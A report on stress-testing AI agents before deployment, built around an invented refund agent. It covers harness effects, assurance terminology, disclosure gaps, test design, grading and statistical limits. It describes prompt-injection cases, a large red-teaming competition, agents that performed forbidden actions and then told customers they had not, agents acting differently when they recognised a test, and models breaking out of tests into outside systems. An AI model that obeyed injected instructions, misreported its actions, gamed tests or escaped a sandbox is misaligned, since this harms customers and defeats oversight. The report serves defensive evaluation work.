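# Stress testing of AI agents before deployment: who tests, who certifies and who is responsible

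## The companies between a model and its users, and the gap in testing

Stress testing an AI agent means putting it under hostile, faulty or unusual conditions to find out how it fails. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, usually through tools. It can look up an order, send an email or move money, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Companies use agents for customer service, sales, programming and office work. Many bought their agents from software firms, most of which did not train the language model inside. Whether anyone tested an agent before deployment therefore depends on which company one asks and how much of the agent that company had access to.

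Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy, refunds the money and replies to the customer. The retailer lets the agent refund up to $100 on its own and wants an employee to approve anything larger. Three companies are involved in this example. The model developer trained the language model, the agent builder is a software firm that built the agent on that model and sold it to the retailer, and the retailer is the deployer. One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for instance, trains models and also builds agents on them.

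The example is invented, but according to the Korean outlet Digital Today, Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity, has described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself.

### Who controls what, and who can see it

The model developer controls the training and the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Training shapes the model's general habits, such as how readily it gives in to an insistent customer.

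The agent builder adds the standing instructions, tools, memory and guardrails (checks that block certain inputs or actions) that let a text generator carry out tasks. Engineers call this layer the harness, or the scaffold. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the software and settings through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. The retailer then supplies the refund policy, the order database, the agent's permissions, the $100 limit and the employee who approves larger sums. The agentic system is the whole arrangement, including the people.

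None of the three companies sees all of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail Breeze, a product that lets customers of the software company HubSpot build their own agents by filling in templates. HubSpot's platform automatically picks the model, which is always one of OpenAI's. The customer decides which actions need approval. Approval is the default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. The index describes the finished agent as a joint product in which neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls or sees what the other put in. HubSpot cannot anticipate every business that will use Breeze, and those businesses cannot inspect the model.

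The companies behind the refund agent have the same blind spots. The agent's builder may not know that the retailer's database holds two customers with nearly the same name. The retailer cannot inspect the model's training, and the model developer may never learn that a refund tool exists. A company that owns more of the chain can see more of it, as OpenAI does with its ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI controls both the model and the harness and can see how people use the agent, but it has little control over the outside tools and websites that the agent encounters.

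### Why a test of the model does not settle how the agent behaves

A model on its own produces text. If the model in the refund agent produces a request to pay out $140, the harness determines whether the payment goes through, a limit blocks it, or the request goes to an employee. A developer who tests the model alone learns how often it produces such requests under the test's conditions, but not whether the retailer's limit works. Anthropic, itself a model developer, acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents* (April 2026) that behaviour depends on the model, harness, tools and environment together, and that an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

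Some failures exist only in the assembled agent. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes six tasks set at an online shop's support desk. In one, a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but no connected tool can issue credits, so any confirmation is false. Another involves two customer accounts that look alike. In a third, a support ticket contains a hidden comment in which the customer claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund. Such text can work as a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material an agent reads to make it act against its user or operator. In the most awkward task, the operator's instructions forbid the agent to tell customers that a refund was denied and have it say that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent anything to Finance. An agent that obeys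 misleads the customer, and the fault began with whoever wrote the instruction.

Researchers can measure how much the harness matters by keeping the model fixed and changing what surrounds it. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, did this in a simulated retail bank whose rules included limits on fee refunds. Four mid-sized models, of the kind a bank can run on its own computers, each worked through 156 cases in five harnesses. In one harness, the bank's software looked everything up beforehand and the model made a single decision. In the other four, the model called tools step by step: with the full rulebook in view, with the rulebook available only through a search tool, with a long customer history added, or with a second copy of the model reviewing every action before it took effect. Huyut scored the actions the agents executed and ignored the agents' own descriptions of them.

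Averaged over the four models, the share of cases handled correctly varied little between harnesses, from 87.3% to 92.1%. The harness made a larger difference for qwen3.8-flash-next, which handled 93.6% of cases correctly with the reviewer but 82.1% when it had to search for the rules, dropping from first place among the four models to last. For another model the harness made no detectable difference, though a test of whether the effect varies by model was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). On fee refunds, the family of rules closest to the retailer's case, the share handled correctly ranged from 87% to 96% depending on the harness.

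In every harness, agents often misapplied rules that require counting days, such as a 14-day withdrawal period, so the model still matters a great deal. The same problem could affect a retailer's refund agent that has to apply a 30-day return window. In 26% of the violations, according to an exploratory analysis, the agent carried out the forbidden action and sent the customer a message denying it, so a reviewer who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

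The differences between harnesses grow when agents are attacked. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) hid hostile instructions in the files, messages and settings that agents handle during ordinary work. With the model GLM-5.2, the attacks succeeded in about 55% of runs in the OpenClaw harness and about 13% in Nanobot. The agent finished its legitimate task in more than 90% of runs in both. Most attacks in OpenClaw succeeded even though the model explicitly flagged the danger in 92% of runs there.

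*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides evidence against the claim that the harness, or scaffold, is everything. The study ran six leading models through about 60,000 scored evaluations, both directly and inside three scaffolds. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, and two of the three scaffolds barely changed the average. But the benchmarks tested answers to questions for bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and flattery of the user, so they provide little evidence about an agent that can pay out money. The small average changes also hide large changes in individual models' scores. With a scaffold that splits a question into pieces and merges the answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on the flattery test and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher, on the same items. Gringras concludes that each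 configuration needs its own test.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for laboratory agents and adds that builders, who already retest an agent's capabilities when they change its harness, should retest its safety too. A good safety result for the model still gives the refund agent's builder a starting point and helps distinguish faults that came with the model from those the harness introduced.

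### Testing, auditing, assuring and certifying

People who sell, buy or regulate agent testing use several terms that sound interchangeable but mean different things. A retailer that asks for one kind of service and receives another may believe that someone has checked the agent when nobody has.

| Term | Meaning | On the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test | A test that puts an agent under hostile, faulty or unusual conditions to find out how it fails | A tester plants a false note of a manager's approval in an order record and watches whether money moves |
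| Operating envelope | The tasks, data, tools, limits and approval rules within which an agent has permission to work | Refunds on the retailer's own orders, up to $100, with an employee's approval above that |
| Material change | A change to the agent or its surroundings large enough to put an earlier test result in doubt | The retailer raises the limit to $500, or the builder switches to a newer model |
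| Audit | A check of evidence about a company's controls against written criteria | An auditor compares the payment tool's settings and logs with a rule that such tools must have a limit |
| Assurance | An evidence-based judgement, by someone independent of the builder and operator, on whether a system's controls work | A reviewer with no part in building or running the agent concludes that the $100 limit holds, and lists what remains open |
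| Certification | A formal statement that a system or organisation meets specified criteria | A certifier states that the builder's product meets a published standard |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a tester, auditor or certifier is competent | A recognised body confirms that the audit firm is fit to examine agents |

Several of these definitions follow proposals that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm that issues a private certificate for agents, made in July 2026. The proposals were part of its response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC used the example of an unauthorised refund. An auditor can check some of the evidence in that case from records of which tools the agent may call, what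 transaction limits apply and what calls it has made. The rest comes from a tester who tries to make the agent exceed its authority. An agent can have flawless records and still fail the test, or pass every test while nobody keeps the logs that an investigator would need after an accident.

AIUC also warns against treating certification as the same thing as assurance. Certification ordinarily shows conformity with a list of criteria, while assurance, in AIUC's sense, concerns one configured agent in one operating environment. If the refund agent's builder earned a certificate in the spring, the retailer can learn something about the product from it, but not whether the retailer's own staff connected the agent to the right database in the autumn.

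The terms "audit" and "assurance" do not have settled meanings. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow their distinction from accounting. They say an audit looks mainly at a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, and tends to be punitive. Assurance includes auditing but also covers how people designed and ran the system, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. They also note that standard ways to train and accredit AI auditors are only beginning to appear. A retailer that hires an auditor for its refund agent may therefore have little basis for judging the auditor's competence.

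Material change is the term most likely to catch a deployer unprepared, because other companies can cause the change. AIUC's list of triggers includes a new model version, revised instructions, new tools or permissions, a different customer population, and new threats. The model developer might update its model and the builder might adopt the update the same week, which would make the retailer's test result out of date even though the retailer changed nothing. AIUC would usually have the deployer retest only what the change affects, and revisit the decision to deploy if the change takes the agent outside its operating envelope.

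Test results are therefore useful only if the testers state what the test covered. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that adopt agents, requires them to specify the claim under test, the method, the pass mark, the workload, the version and how uncertainty is handled. It also requires tests to run through the real connections between the agent and the organisation's systems, because a good average score can hide a few errors that the business could not accept.

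### What companies disclose: the 2025 AI Agent Index

The best public evidence on how much of this testing happens is a survey by Staufer and colleagues at Cambridge, MIT and other institutions. From 95 candidates, they selected 30 prominent agents that operate with limited supervision, handle general tasks and need little set-up. Thirteen automate business processes, twelve are chat products with tools and five work mainly by operating a browser or device. The researchers recorded 45 fields for each agent, including where the company is legally based and how the agent can be stopped in an emergency. They relied on information public by 31 December 2025 and corrections from the companies, and ran no tests of their own.

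Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, making 240 safety fields across the 30 agents. The team found no public information for 135 of them. Business agents, which would include the platform used to build the refund agent, had the largest share of blanks, at 66%. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the team found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents. Thirteen agents showed what the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page calls frontier levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four of those disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

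The four are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All of them come from companies that train their own models, as do the three products with documented third-party testing (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex). No firm in the Index that builds agents on another company's model had published a safety evaluation specific to its agent. The software firm behind the refund agent also builds on another company's model.

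Only five of the 30 agents lacked any documented compliance standard, and many of the rest cited familiar ones for information security. Those standards cover how a company protects data and runs its controls, but an agent on a secure network can still approve a forbidden refund. Some builders also leave the guardrails to their customers. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer said that many developers treat safety as dealt with once they have covered the language model, and publish little or nothing about the agent built around it.

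Staufer and colleagues attribute part of the gap in testing to the chain of companies behind each agent. Model providers, platforms, builders and deployers each control part of the system, and a useful evaluation depends on the tools and freedom the agent has once deployed. As a result, "no single entity bears clear responsibility". They see one advantage in the market's concentration. Nearly all the agents from outside China run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so evaluators can learn something about many products by studying a few models.

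These figures cover only what companies disclosed. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly and published nothing, so the researchers distinguish "none found" from a confirmed "none". Even if the agent was tested, a retailer cannot rely on a test it does not know about. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries; 23% responded, and the developers of only four of the 30 agents commented in substance. The selection favours large companies and popular products and leaves out agents made for a single field, so a refund agent would not qualify, though the platform behind it might. The data are also nearly a year old, and the market is changing quickly. In June 2026 the AI Agent Index home page still presented the 2025 edition, so there is no newer count to check for improvement.

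### A separate layer, or part of everybody's job

Some people conclude from such evidence that something is missing between those who build agents and those who use them. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a critical gap between model benchmarks and agents in production. It proposes to fill the gap with a gate consisting of a formal operating envelope, test scenarios derived from regulations and business rules, and a certificate marked approved, conditional or rejected. The larger claim is that this work needs testers separate from both the builder and the deployer. The builder wants to sell the agent, and the retailer's project team wants to launch it and probably has little practice in attacking software. Kim and colleagues favour third parties because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest and their findings carry more weight.

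The opposing view is that no layer is missing and that testing is part of each party's job. The developer should test the model, the builder the harness, and the retailer the agent in its own shop. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) takes this approach in practice, with a checklist for the organisation that deploys the agent. The checklist includes recording every step the agent takes, having people who know the business review a sample for recurring mistakes, and deciding which actions need human review beforehand, which afterwards, and which need none. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats testing as a stage in an agent's life, with criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing it, though it concedes that this stage has fewer established practices than others.

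There are good reasons for a company to test the agent it uses. The retailer knows its refund policy better than an outside tester does, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may lack access to the data they need. An outside assessment can also make a company's own staff careless. AIUC, which discloses that it profits from third-party assurance, warns that reliance on a few assurers or testing methods could spread the same false confidence across many firms. It accepts that an internal team can do the review if that team is competent and independent of development and daily operations. It leaves the decision to deploy, and the accountability, with the institution that uses the agent.

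Both camps want somebody to test the assembled agent. They disagree about whether a deployer can do it with its own staff, and how far it can trust a builder's report when it cannot inspect the product itself. A large bank may have an independent control department available to do the testing, but a mid-sized retailer probably does not. For the retailer, much depends on who pays the tester, who can read the findings, and who bears the loss when the agent refunds the wrong customer.

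## How an agent is stress-tested, and what a passed test proves

A stress test of the refund agent starts with a list of the harms the agent could cause. It could refund the wrong customer, refund the same kettle twice, exceed the $100 limit, give one shopper's address to another, or promise money that never arrives. It could also turn down refunds that the retailer owes, which is easy to overlook because the retailer loses no money when the agent refuses a refund. The tester writes down the evidence that would reveal each harm. For a double payment, this would be two entries in the payment ledger for one kettle.

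The retailer and the tester should agree on the pass mark before either knows how well the agent will do. For some harms the only sensible mark is zero occurrences, so a single payment above $100 without an employee's approval fails the agent. For others they can accept some failures, for example by requiring that 95% of valid refunds be paid correctly. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, advises testers in *AI security testing* to decide beforehand which parts of the system they will test, how deeply and with how many cases. It also advises them to list in their report the threats that nobody tested.

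### A copy of the shop, with believable records

The tester needs a copy of the shop in which to attack the agent without moving real money. The copy should include an order database of invented customers, a mailbox, the refund policy, and a payment tool that records payments without making them. The agent should have the same model version, instructions, tools and limits that the retailer will use. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a system for testing agents that change records. The system fixes this configuration before a run and stores the initial state, the final state and receipts for the tool calls, so that someone who doubts the report can check it without running the agent again. The copy also has to be sealed off from outside systems, because in 2026 models from several leading labs got into real companies' systems during tests.

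Careless records can make a dangerous agent look safe. A recent example involves garak, an open-source scanner from the chip company NVIDIA that looks for weaknesses in language models. Its AgentBreaker component attacks agents that use tools. According to garak's documentation, AgentBreaker uses a model to look for weak points in each tool and write attacks, then determines from the conversation whether an attack succeeded. On 2 December 2026, Red Hat Developers, a publication of the software company Red Hat, reported an evaluation of AgentBreaker on customer-support, travel-booking and medical-record workflows.

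Most of the attacks never reached the controls they were meant to test. According to the summary in AI in Testing Daily's *Testing IDs, Voice Languages, and Agent Safety Rails* (2026), 84.6% of tool calls were invalid when the limit was 10 requests, and 55.8% when it was 50. A missing customer or patient ID accounted for 98.1% of the invalid calls. In the 50-request runs, when a call returned valid data, the agents broke policy 79% of the time. In one medical case, somebody posing as a Dr. Morgan got a note saved to a patient's health record without a clinician's approval. A tester who counted every failed call as a resisted attack would have reported that the agent was fairly safe. Testers of the refund agent should therefore fill the database with orders that an attacker could plausibly name.

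Faults in the copy can also make an agent look less able than it is. *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the third such exercise by a network of government bodies from Singapore, Japan, the UK and elsewhere. In its cybersecurity part, two models ran into bugs in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The participants recommend reading the records of failed runs to check that success was possible.

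### Ordinary, faulty and hostile requests

Once the copy is running, the tester writes scenarios. Many should be routine, both because most of the agent's work will be routine and to check that the agent hasn't become suspicious of everybody, which would make it useless to a shop.

| Scenario | What the tester sets up | What the records must show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | A $40 kettle arrives broken and the customer writes within the time limit | One $40 refund on that order, and no other change |
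| Duplicate request | The customer complains by chat and again by email an hour later | Still one refund |
| System outage | The payment tool takes the request, then goes down before confirming it | One refund, or a case waiting for an employee |
| Corrupted record | The order shows a delivery date earlier than the purchase date | No refund until an employee has looked |
| Split claim | The customer asks for a $140 refund as two payments of $70 | No payment without an employee's approval |
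| Prompt injection | An email contains hidden text that claims a manager has approved $400 | No payment, and a case waiting for an employee |

The outage is hard to handle because an agent that retries may pay twice, while one that gives up may tell the customer that no payment was made when the money has already gone. A careful agent looks up the payment before retrying or giving up.

Testers often leave corrupted records out of their tests, because an ordinary software test checks only that the agent called the right tool in the right format. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Synthetic Tool-Return Fault Injection for AI Agents* (2026) recommends placing a small program between the agent and its tools to replace some normal replies with contradictory ones. The briefing cites research in which agents adopted corrupted results in more than a third of cases, and in 68% for web search. They often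 passed on the false answer even after recognising the conflict. The briefing also recommends having ordinary software reject impossible records instead of trusting the model to notice them.

To test for prompt injection, the tester has to consider everything the agent reads. Red Hat (2026), which publishes an open-source tool for attacking agents in the environment where they run, lists calendar invitations, log entries, database records and the replies of a compromised tool as places where an attacker can hide instructions. The retailer's customers write some of what its agent reads, including emails and perhaps the delivery notes on an order.

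### What two thousand attackers found

A tester working alone can think of only a limited number of attacks. The best-documented attempt to overcome this limit was a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 invented workplaces, for prizes totalling $171,800. The contestants did not know which model they were attacking, and they saw at once whether an attack had worked. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of those got an agent to break its rules. In one scenario, contestants had to get a clerk's assistant to reveal another patient's medical records, and in another they had to get a pharmacy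 agent to sell insulin at ten times the legal maximum price.

Every model failed repeatedly. Attacks typed into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in material the agent read. For forbidden actions, the category that would include an improper refund, the figures were 4.2% and 36.8%. Part of that gap may reflect differences between the scenarios, since contestants did not always try both routes to the same goal. Even so, the retailer's tester should probably spend more time on emails and order notes than on hostile chat messages.

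The organisers then collected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. A single attempt produced violations for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and within 10 to 100 attempts most agents had failed on nearly all of them. A tester who tries each attack only once would therefore miss many failures. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses, so an attacker could develop an attack on one shop's agent and use it on another's. Larger or more capable models were not consistently more resistant.

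These rates are for models from spring 2025, so they are a poor guide to how often attacks on a current agent would succeed. The scoring may also have favoured the attackers. An AI system made the first judgement and human experts heard appeals, but contestants had a reason to appeal only when the system had missed a successful attack. The organisers applied a stricter AI judge before adding attacks to the permanent collection, which they planned to keep private and update through later competitions.

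### Grading the records and not the reply

To decide whether an agent passed a run, the tester should compare the database before and after it. The agent's own message is poor evidence. In Huyut's simulated bank, agents carried out forbidden actions and told the customer they had not.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and four universities built a benchmark on this principle. Its 507 tasks come from five kinds of business, and the retail tasks include changing or refunding part of an order. A second model plays the customer and gives some facts only when the agent asks for them. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the database. At the end, the software scores each of a set of checks as 1 or 0 and multiplies the scores, so a correct refund scores zero if the agent also altered another customer's order. The agent can take any route to a correct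 result. Many of the failed attempts made valid changes to the database and ended normally, so a tester who looked only for error messages would have passed them.

Even a check of the database's final state can miss a violation. Suppose the agent refunds $140 and an employee approves the payment a minute later. The database shows the right amount and an approval, but the agent broke the rule by paying before it had that approval. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with 50 long tasks modelled on the work of a large payments company. In one example, an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent that pays out $60 has broken the requirement, even if later refunds restore the balance. A run succeeds only if the agent reached the goal, followed the rules at every step, and left protected records alone.

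The extra conditions matter more for some models than for others. Claude Opus 5 reached the goal in 64.0% of runs and met all three conditions in every one of those, though it had only one run per task. Counting only runs that met all three conditions lowered GPT-6 Sol's success rate from 64.7% to 61.3%, and that of the smaller Qwen3.8-27B from 42.0% to 32.7%. Qwen reached the goal improperly in 14 of its 150 runs, and in eight of those it tried to act before getting approval, which the system blocked. Zhao and colleagues found that much of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's difficulty was in communicating with the customer. Its success rate rose from 43.3% to 70.0% when the customer's opening message contained every relevant fact, compared with 50.0% when the agent received the right documents. A test that gives the refund agent a complete complaint will overstate how well it performs, since real customers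 forget to give the order number.

Zhao and colleagues also tested their grader. They ran a reference solution for every task to prove it could be completed, then gave the grader deliberate violations to see whether it detected them. A retailer can ask its tester to do the same at little cost, by planting a forbidden refund and checking that the test reports it.

Some harms, such as misleading a customer about their rights or disclosing an address in a chat message, leave no trace in a database. Testers often have another language model judge the transcript, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. In the joint exercise, participants gave two agents about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and people checked the verdicts of two AI judges. One judge disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in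 most languages the AI judges were more lenient. UK AISI concludes that AI judges cannot yet reliably replace people for this work.

Even in their best languages, the two agents behaved safely in only about 57% and 35% of cases. The earlier exercise, which tested only conversation, produced scores of around 99%. The two exercises used different tasks and models, and the dataset was small, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much harder it is to act safely than to talk safely.

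AI judges did worse in the AgentBreaker evaluation. A judge built on the model Gemma 4 31B disagreed with the evidence in the database in 668 of 1,237 cases, or 54%, while random guessing would have disagreed in about half. The design may partly explain this. According to garak's documentation, a model reaches its verdict from the text of the agent's reply, the tool under attack and the attack itself, with a default confidence cutoff of 0.7. A judge working from the reply has to rely on the agent's account of what happened in the database. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) also examines how the choice of judge affects the success rates that garak reports, and proposes a separate check on the judge's decisions. For tests involving money, the simplest remedy is to have ordinary software check the ledger and use the AI judge only for the agent's written replies, with people reviewing a sample.

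### Why one success is not enough

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may handle a complaint properly on Monday and botch the same complaint on Tuesday. The tester therefore resets the shop and repeats each scenario. The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that all k repeats succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

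pass^k = p × p × … × p = p^k.

An agent that succeeds in 90% of single runs has a 0.9^8, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The probability that all k attempts succeed is called pass^k. Published results often use pass@k instead, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent and eight attempts, pass@k is 99.999999%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, but a retailer needs pass^k because it can't throw away bad refunds.

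Li and colleagues ran each of their tasks 20 times with 18 models. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs and got all 20 repeats right on 47.5% of tasks. Kimi-K3 was about nine points behind on single runs, at 57.4%, but about thirty points behind on getting all 20 right, at 17.6%. Zhao and colleagues found a similar decline over only three repeats, where GPT-6 Sol fell from 61.3% to 40.0%.

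By the same formula, if Claude had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about three tasks in 10,000. It did so on almost half the tasks, so it must handle some correctly nearly every time and often fail on others. A retailer can use that information to set the agent's operating envelope. If the agent passes every repeat on broken items but fails some on partly used gift cards, the retailer can send the gift card cases to an employee.

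### Fixing the agent and testing it again

When the agent fails, someone fixes it and the tester runs the same cases again. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes this process for a demonstration bank-support agent, using ASSERT, a free testing tool from Microsoft. The bank requires the agent to verify authorisation before reading or changing a sensitive client's records. From that requirement, ASSERT generated conversations about deposit accounts, loans, brokerage records and client records, and recorded which tools the agent called and in what order.

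The agent had a sound authorisation check for deposit accounts, but the developers had never connected it to the services they added later. Microsoft compared possible fixes on the same 72 prompts. Before any fix, the agent broke the rule in 8% of cases. A sterner instruction reduced that to 6%, a difference of two prompts if the percentages cover all 72. A rule in the software around the agent, which applied the same check to every service, reduced it to zero.

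A second fault concerned people who claimed authority that they could not prove. Nothing in the database distinguished them from people with real authority, so no simple rule would work. On 120 new cases, a tougher instruction and a classifier (a model that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable) both stopped all the violations. But the agent with the tougher instruction mishandled 47% of the cases in which it should have helped, compared with 27% for both the agent with the classifier and the original agent. If Microsoft had measured only violations, the two fixes would have looked equally good. Microsoft, which sells AI products and built the demonstration itself, cautions that the figures illustrate a method and not how often real agents fail.

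Using the same cases makes the comparison fair, but each round of fixes fits the agent more closely to those cases, so the final result should come from cases that nobody looked at while fixing the agent. Microsoft gives similar advice and used new cases for the second fault. The tester must also retest after a material change, and some schemes also set a timetable, such as the quarterly retests for AIUC's certificate.

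### What 5,000 clean runs leave open

Suppose the fixes work and the refund agent gets through 5,000 runs without a single failure. The retailer would like to know how often it might still fail. Let p be the true chance of failure on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

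(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 5,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 5,000 runs without a failure. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. At a rate of 0.06%, the agent would fail on about 600 of a million refund requests. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about three million clean runs. A single failure among the 5,000 runs would raise the upper bound from 0.06% to about 0.095%.

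Six hundred failures in a million may be tolerable when they are honest mistakes. If each one cost the full $100, the retailer would lose $60,000, perhaps less than its staff would have lost through their own errors. Attackers change the calculation because they can keep trying. Someone with a 0.06% chance per attempt who makes 10,000 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0006)^10,000 ≈ 99.75%.

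Real attackers also learn from their failures, as the competition's contestants did, so their later attempts are more dangerous than the formula implies. But the retailer can notice 10,000 strange refund requests and block the account. Limiting attempts may protect the retailer better than running another thousand tests.

The bound also assumes that the runs are a random sample of what the agent will encounter in use, which is rarely true of agent tests. Suppose only 100 of the 5,000 runs contained a prompt injection. The bound for those attacks is then 3/100, or 3%, because the other 4,900 runs don't count towards it. An attacker will send only prompt injections, and at a 3% success rate, 100 attempts give a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

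Repeating scenarios causes a similar problem. If the 5,000 runs consist of 50 scenarios repeated 100 times each, the tester learns a lot about those 50 situations but little about others. At the extreme, where the agent either always passes or always fails a given scenario, the 5,000 runs provide no more information about new requests than 50 runs would, and the bound is about 6%. After a material change to the shop, the sample no longer represents it.

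A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In 2026, people reviewing records of agent tests noticed agents acting as though they knew their surroundings were simulated. If an agent is more careful when it recognises a test, the 5,000 runs measure that more careful behaviour, and further runs in the same copy will not correct the error. UK AISI's account of the joint exercise recommends realistic tasks and tools partly for this reason. Placeholder data, such as a customer called "Test User 7" ordering one "sample item", makes a test easy to recognise.

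The retailer can depend less on the simulation by first giving the agent a random sample of real requests and having an employee approve every refund before any money moves. Because those requests come from actual customers, the 3/n bound roughly holds for ordinary business, as long as that business stays the same. The bound is still little guide to how the agent will handle attackers, who may not turn up until it is paying out without supervision.

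If the $100 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, it depends on the model's behaviour, and all the uncertainty above applies. If the payment tool enforces the limit, the tester can check it without involving the model. OWASP recommends sending specially made requests directly to the layer that controls access. The tester would try $100, $100.01, a negative amount, a different currency and two payments of $70 on one order. Ordinary software gives the same answer to the same request every time, so a few dozen well-chosen requests can establish more about this limit than thousands of conversations. The result holds whatever somebody persuades the model to do, provided that the agent has no other way to pay.

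### Who can run the test, and who owns the tools

A retailer with a few competent engineers could test its own agent without a laboratory, using ASSERT or a similar tool, as long as it can see what the agent did. ASSERT relies on a record of the agent's tool calls. If the builder's platform does not supply one, the retailer can check only the agent's replies and its own database. The builder can see the tool calls and can reuse its tests for every customer. A hired tester needs access from both the retailer and the builder, and is usually paid by one of them.

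Many companies launch agents without testing them, and Forrester, a research and advisory firm, describes a run of calls with such organisations. At a minimum, it wants someone to try every feature as a customer would before launch, though it stresses that this will catch only the most obvious failures. It also recommends that a team spend at least a day trying to break the agent. Forrester says companies without a formal testing programme should hire testers or pay a testing firm.

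Testers will probably use other people's tools, and the owners of those tools have their own interests. In 2026 OpenAI bought Promptfoo, a firm whose software attacks and evaluates AI applications. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists Promptfoo with about 27,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity) on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with about 10,000 for garak. As of November 2026 the software was still open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. The community edition was free for up to 10,000 test requests a month.

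If the refund agent runs on an OpenAI model, the builder may look for faults in it with Promptfoo, a tool that OpenAI now also owns. Ownership does not show that OpenAI has softened any test. The open licence gives users some protection, because they can read the code and keep using an older version if OpenAI removes something useful. It helps them less if OpenAI's staff never add certain attacks. A tester who uses Promptfoo can still be independent of OpenAI, but should state in the report which tool and version produced the attacks, and who owns the tool.

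It is hard to find a testing tool whose owner has no stake in the market. NVIDIA publishes garak, and Microsoft publishes ASSERT and PyRIT, another tool for attacking models. According to the Agent Security Index, the security company Zscaler owns the testing firm SPLX, and another security company, CrowdStrike, has announced a deal for Dreadnode. Two of the free alternatives come from institutions that do not sell models. Inspect is from the UK AI Security Institute, and AgentDojo is from the university ETH Zurich. A tester could take attacks from two tools with different owners and grade the results against the retailer's ledger, so that no tool's owner decides whether the refund agent has passed.

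## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The refund agent's builder buys access to a language model that the model's developer has already tested, often with outside help. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests in areas including deception, resistance to oversight, hacking and long periods of unsupervised work. Outside testers often got the finished model shortly before release, and their time with it ranged from less than a week to more than 20 working days.

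In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough. Apollo tests models for scheming, or secretly working against their developers. Developers use new models internally long before they sell them, so a model could do damage before any outsider sees it. The risk also depends on what the company monitors and how its staff respond to warnings, and a tester who has only the model cannot examine either. Apollo points to an incident disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It argues that the problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. Apollo has an interest in this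 conclusion, since it wants to work as an embedded evaluator.

### METR at Anthropic

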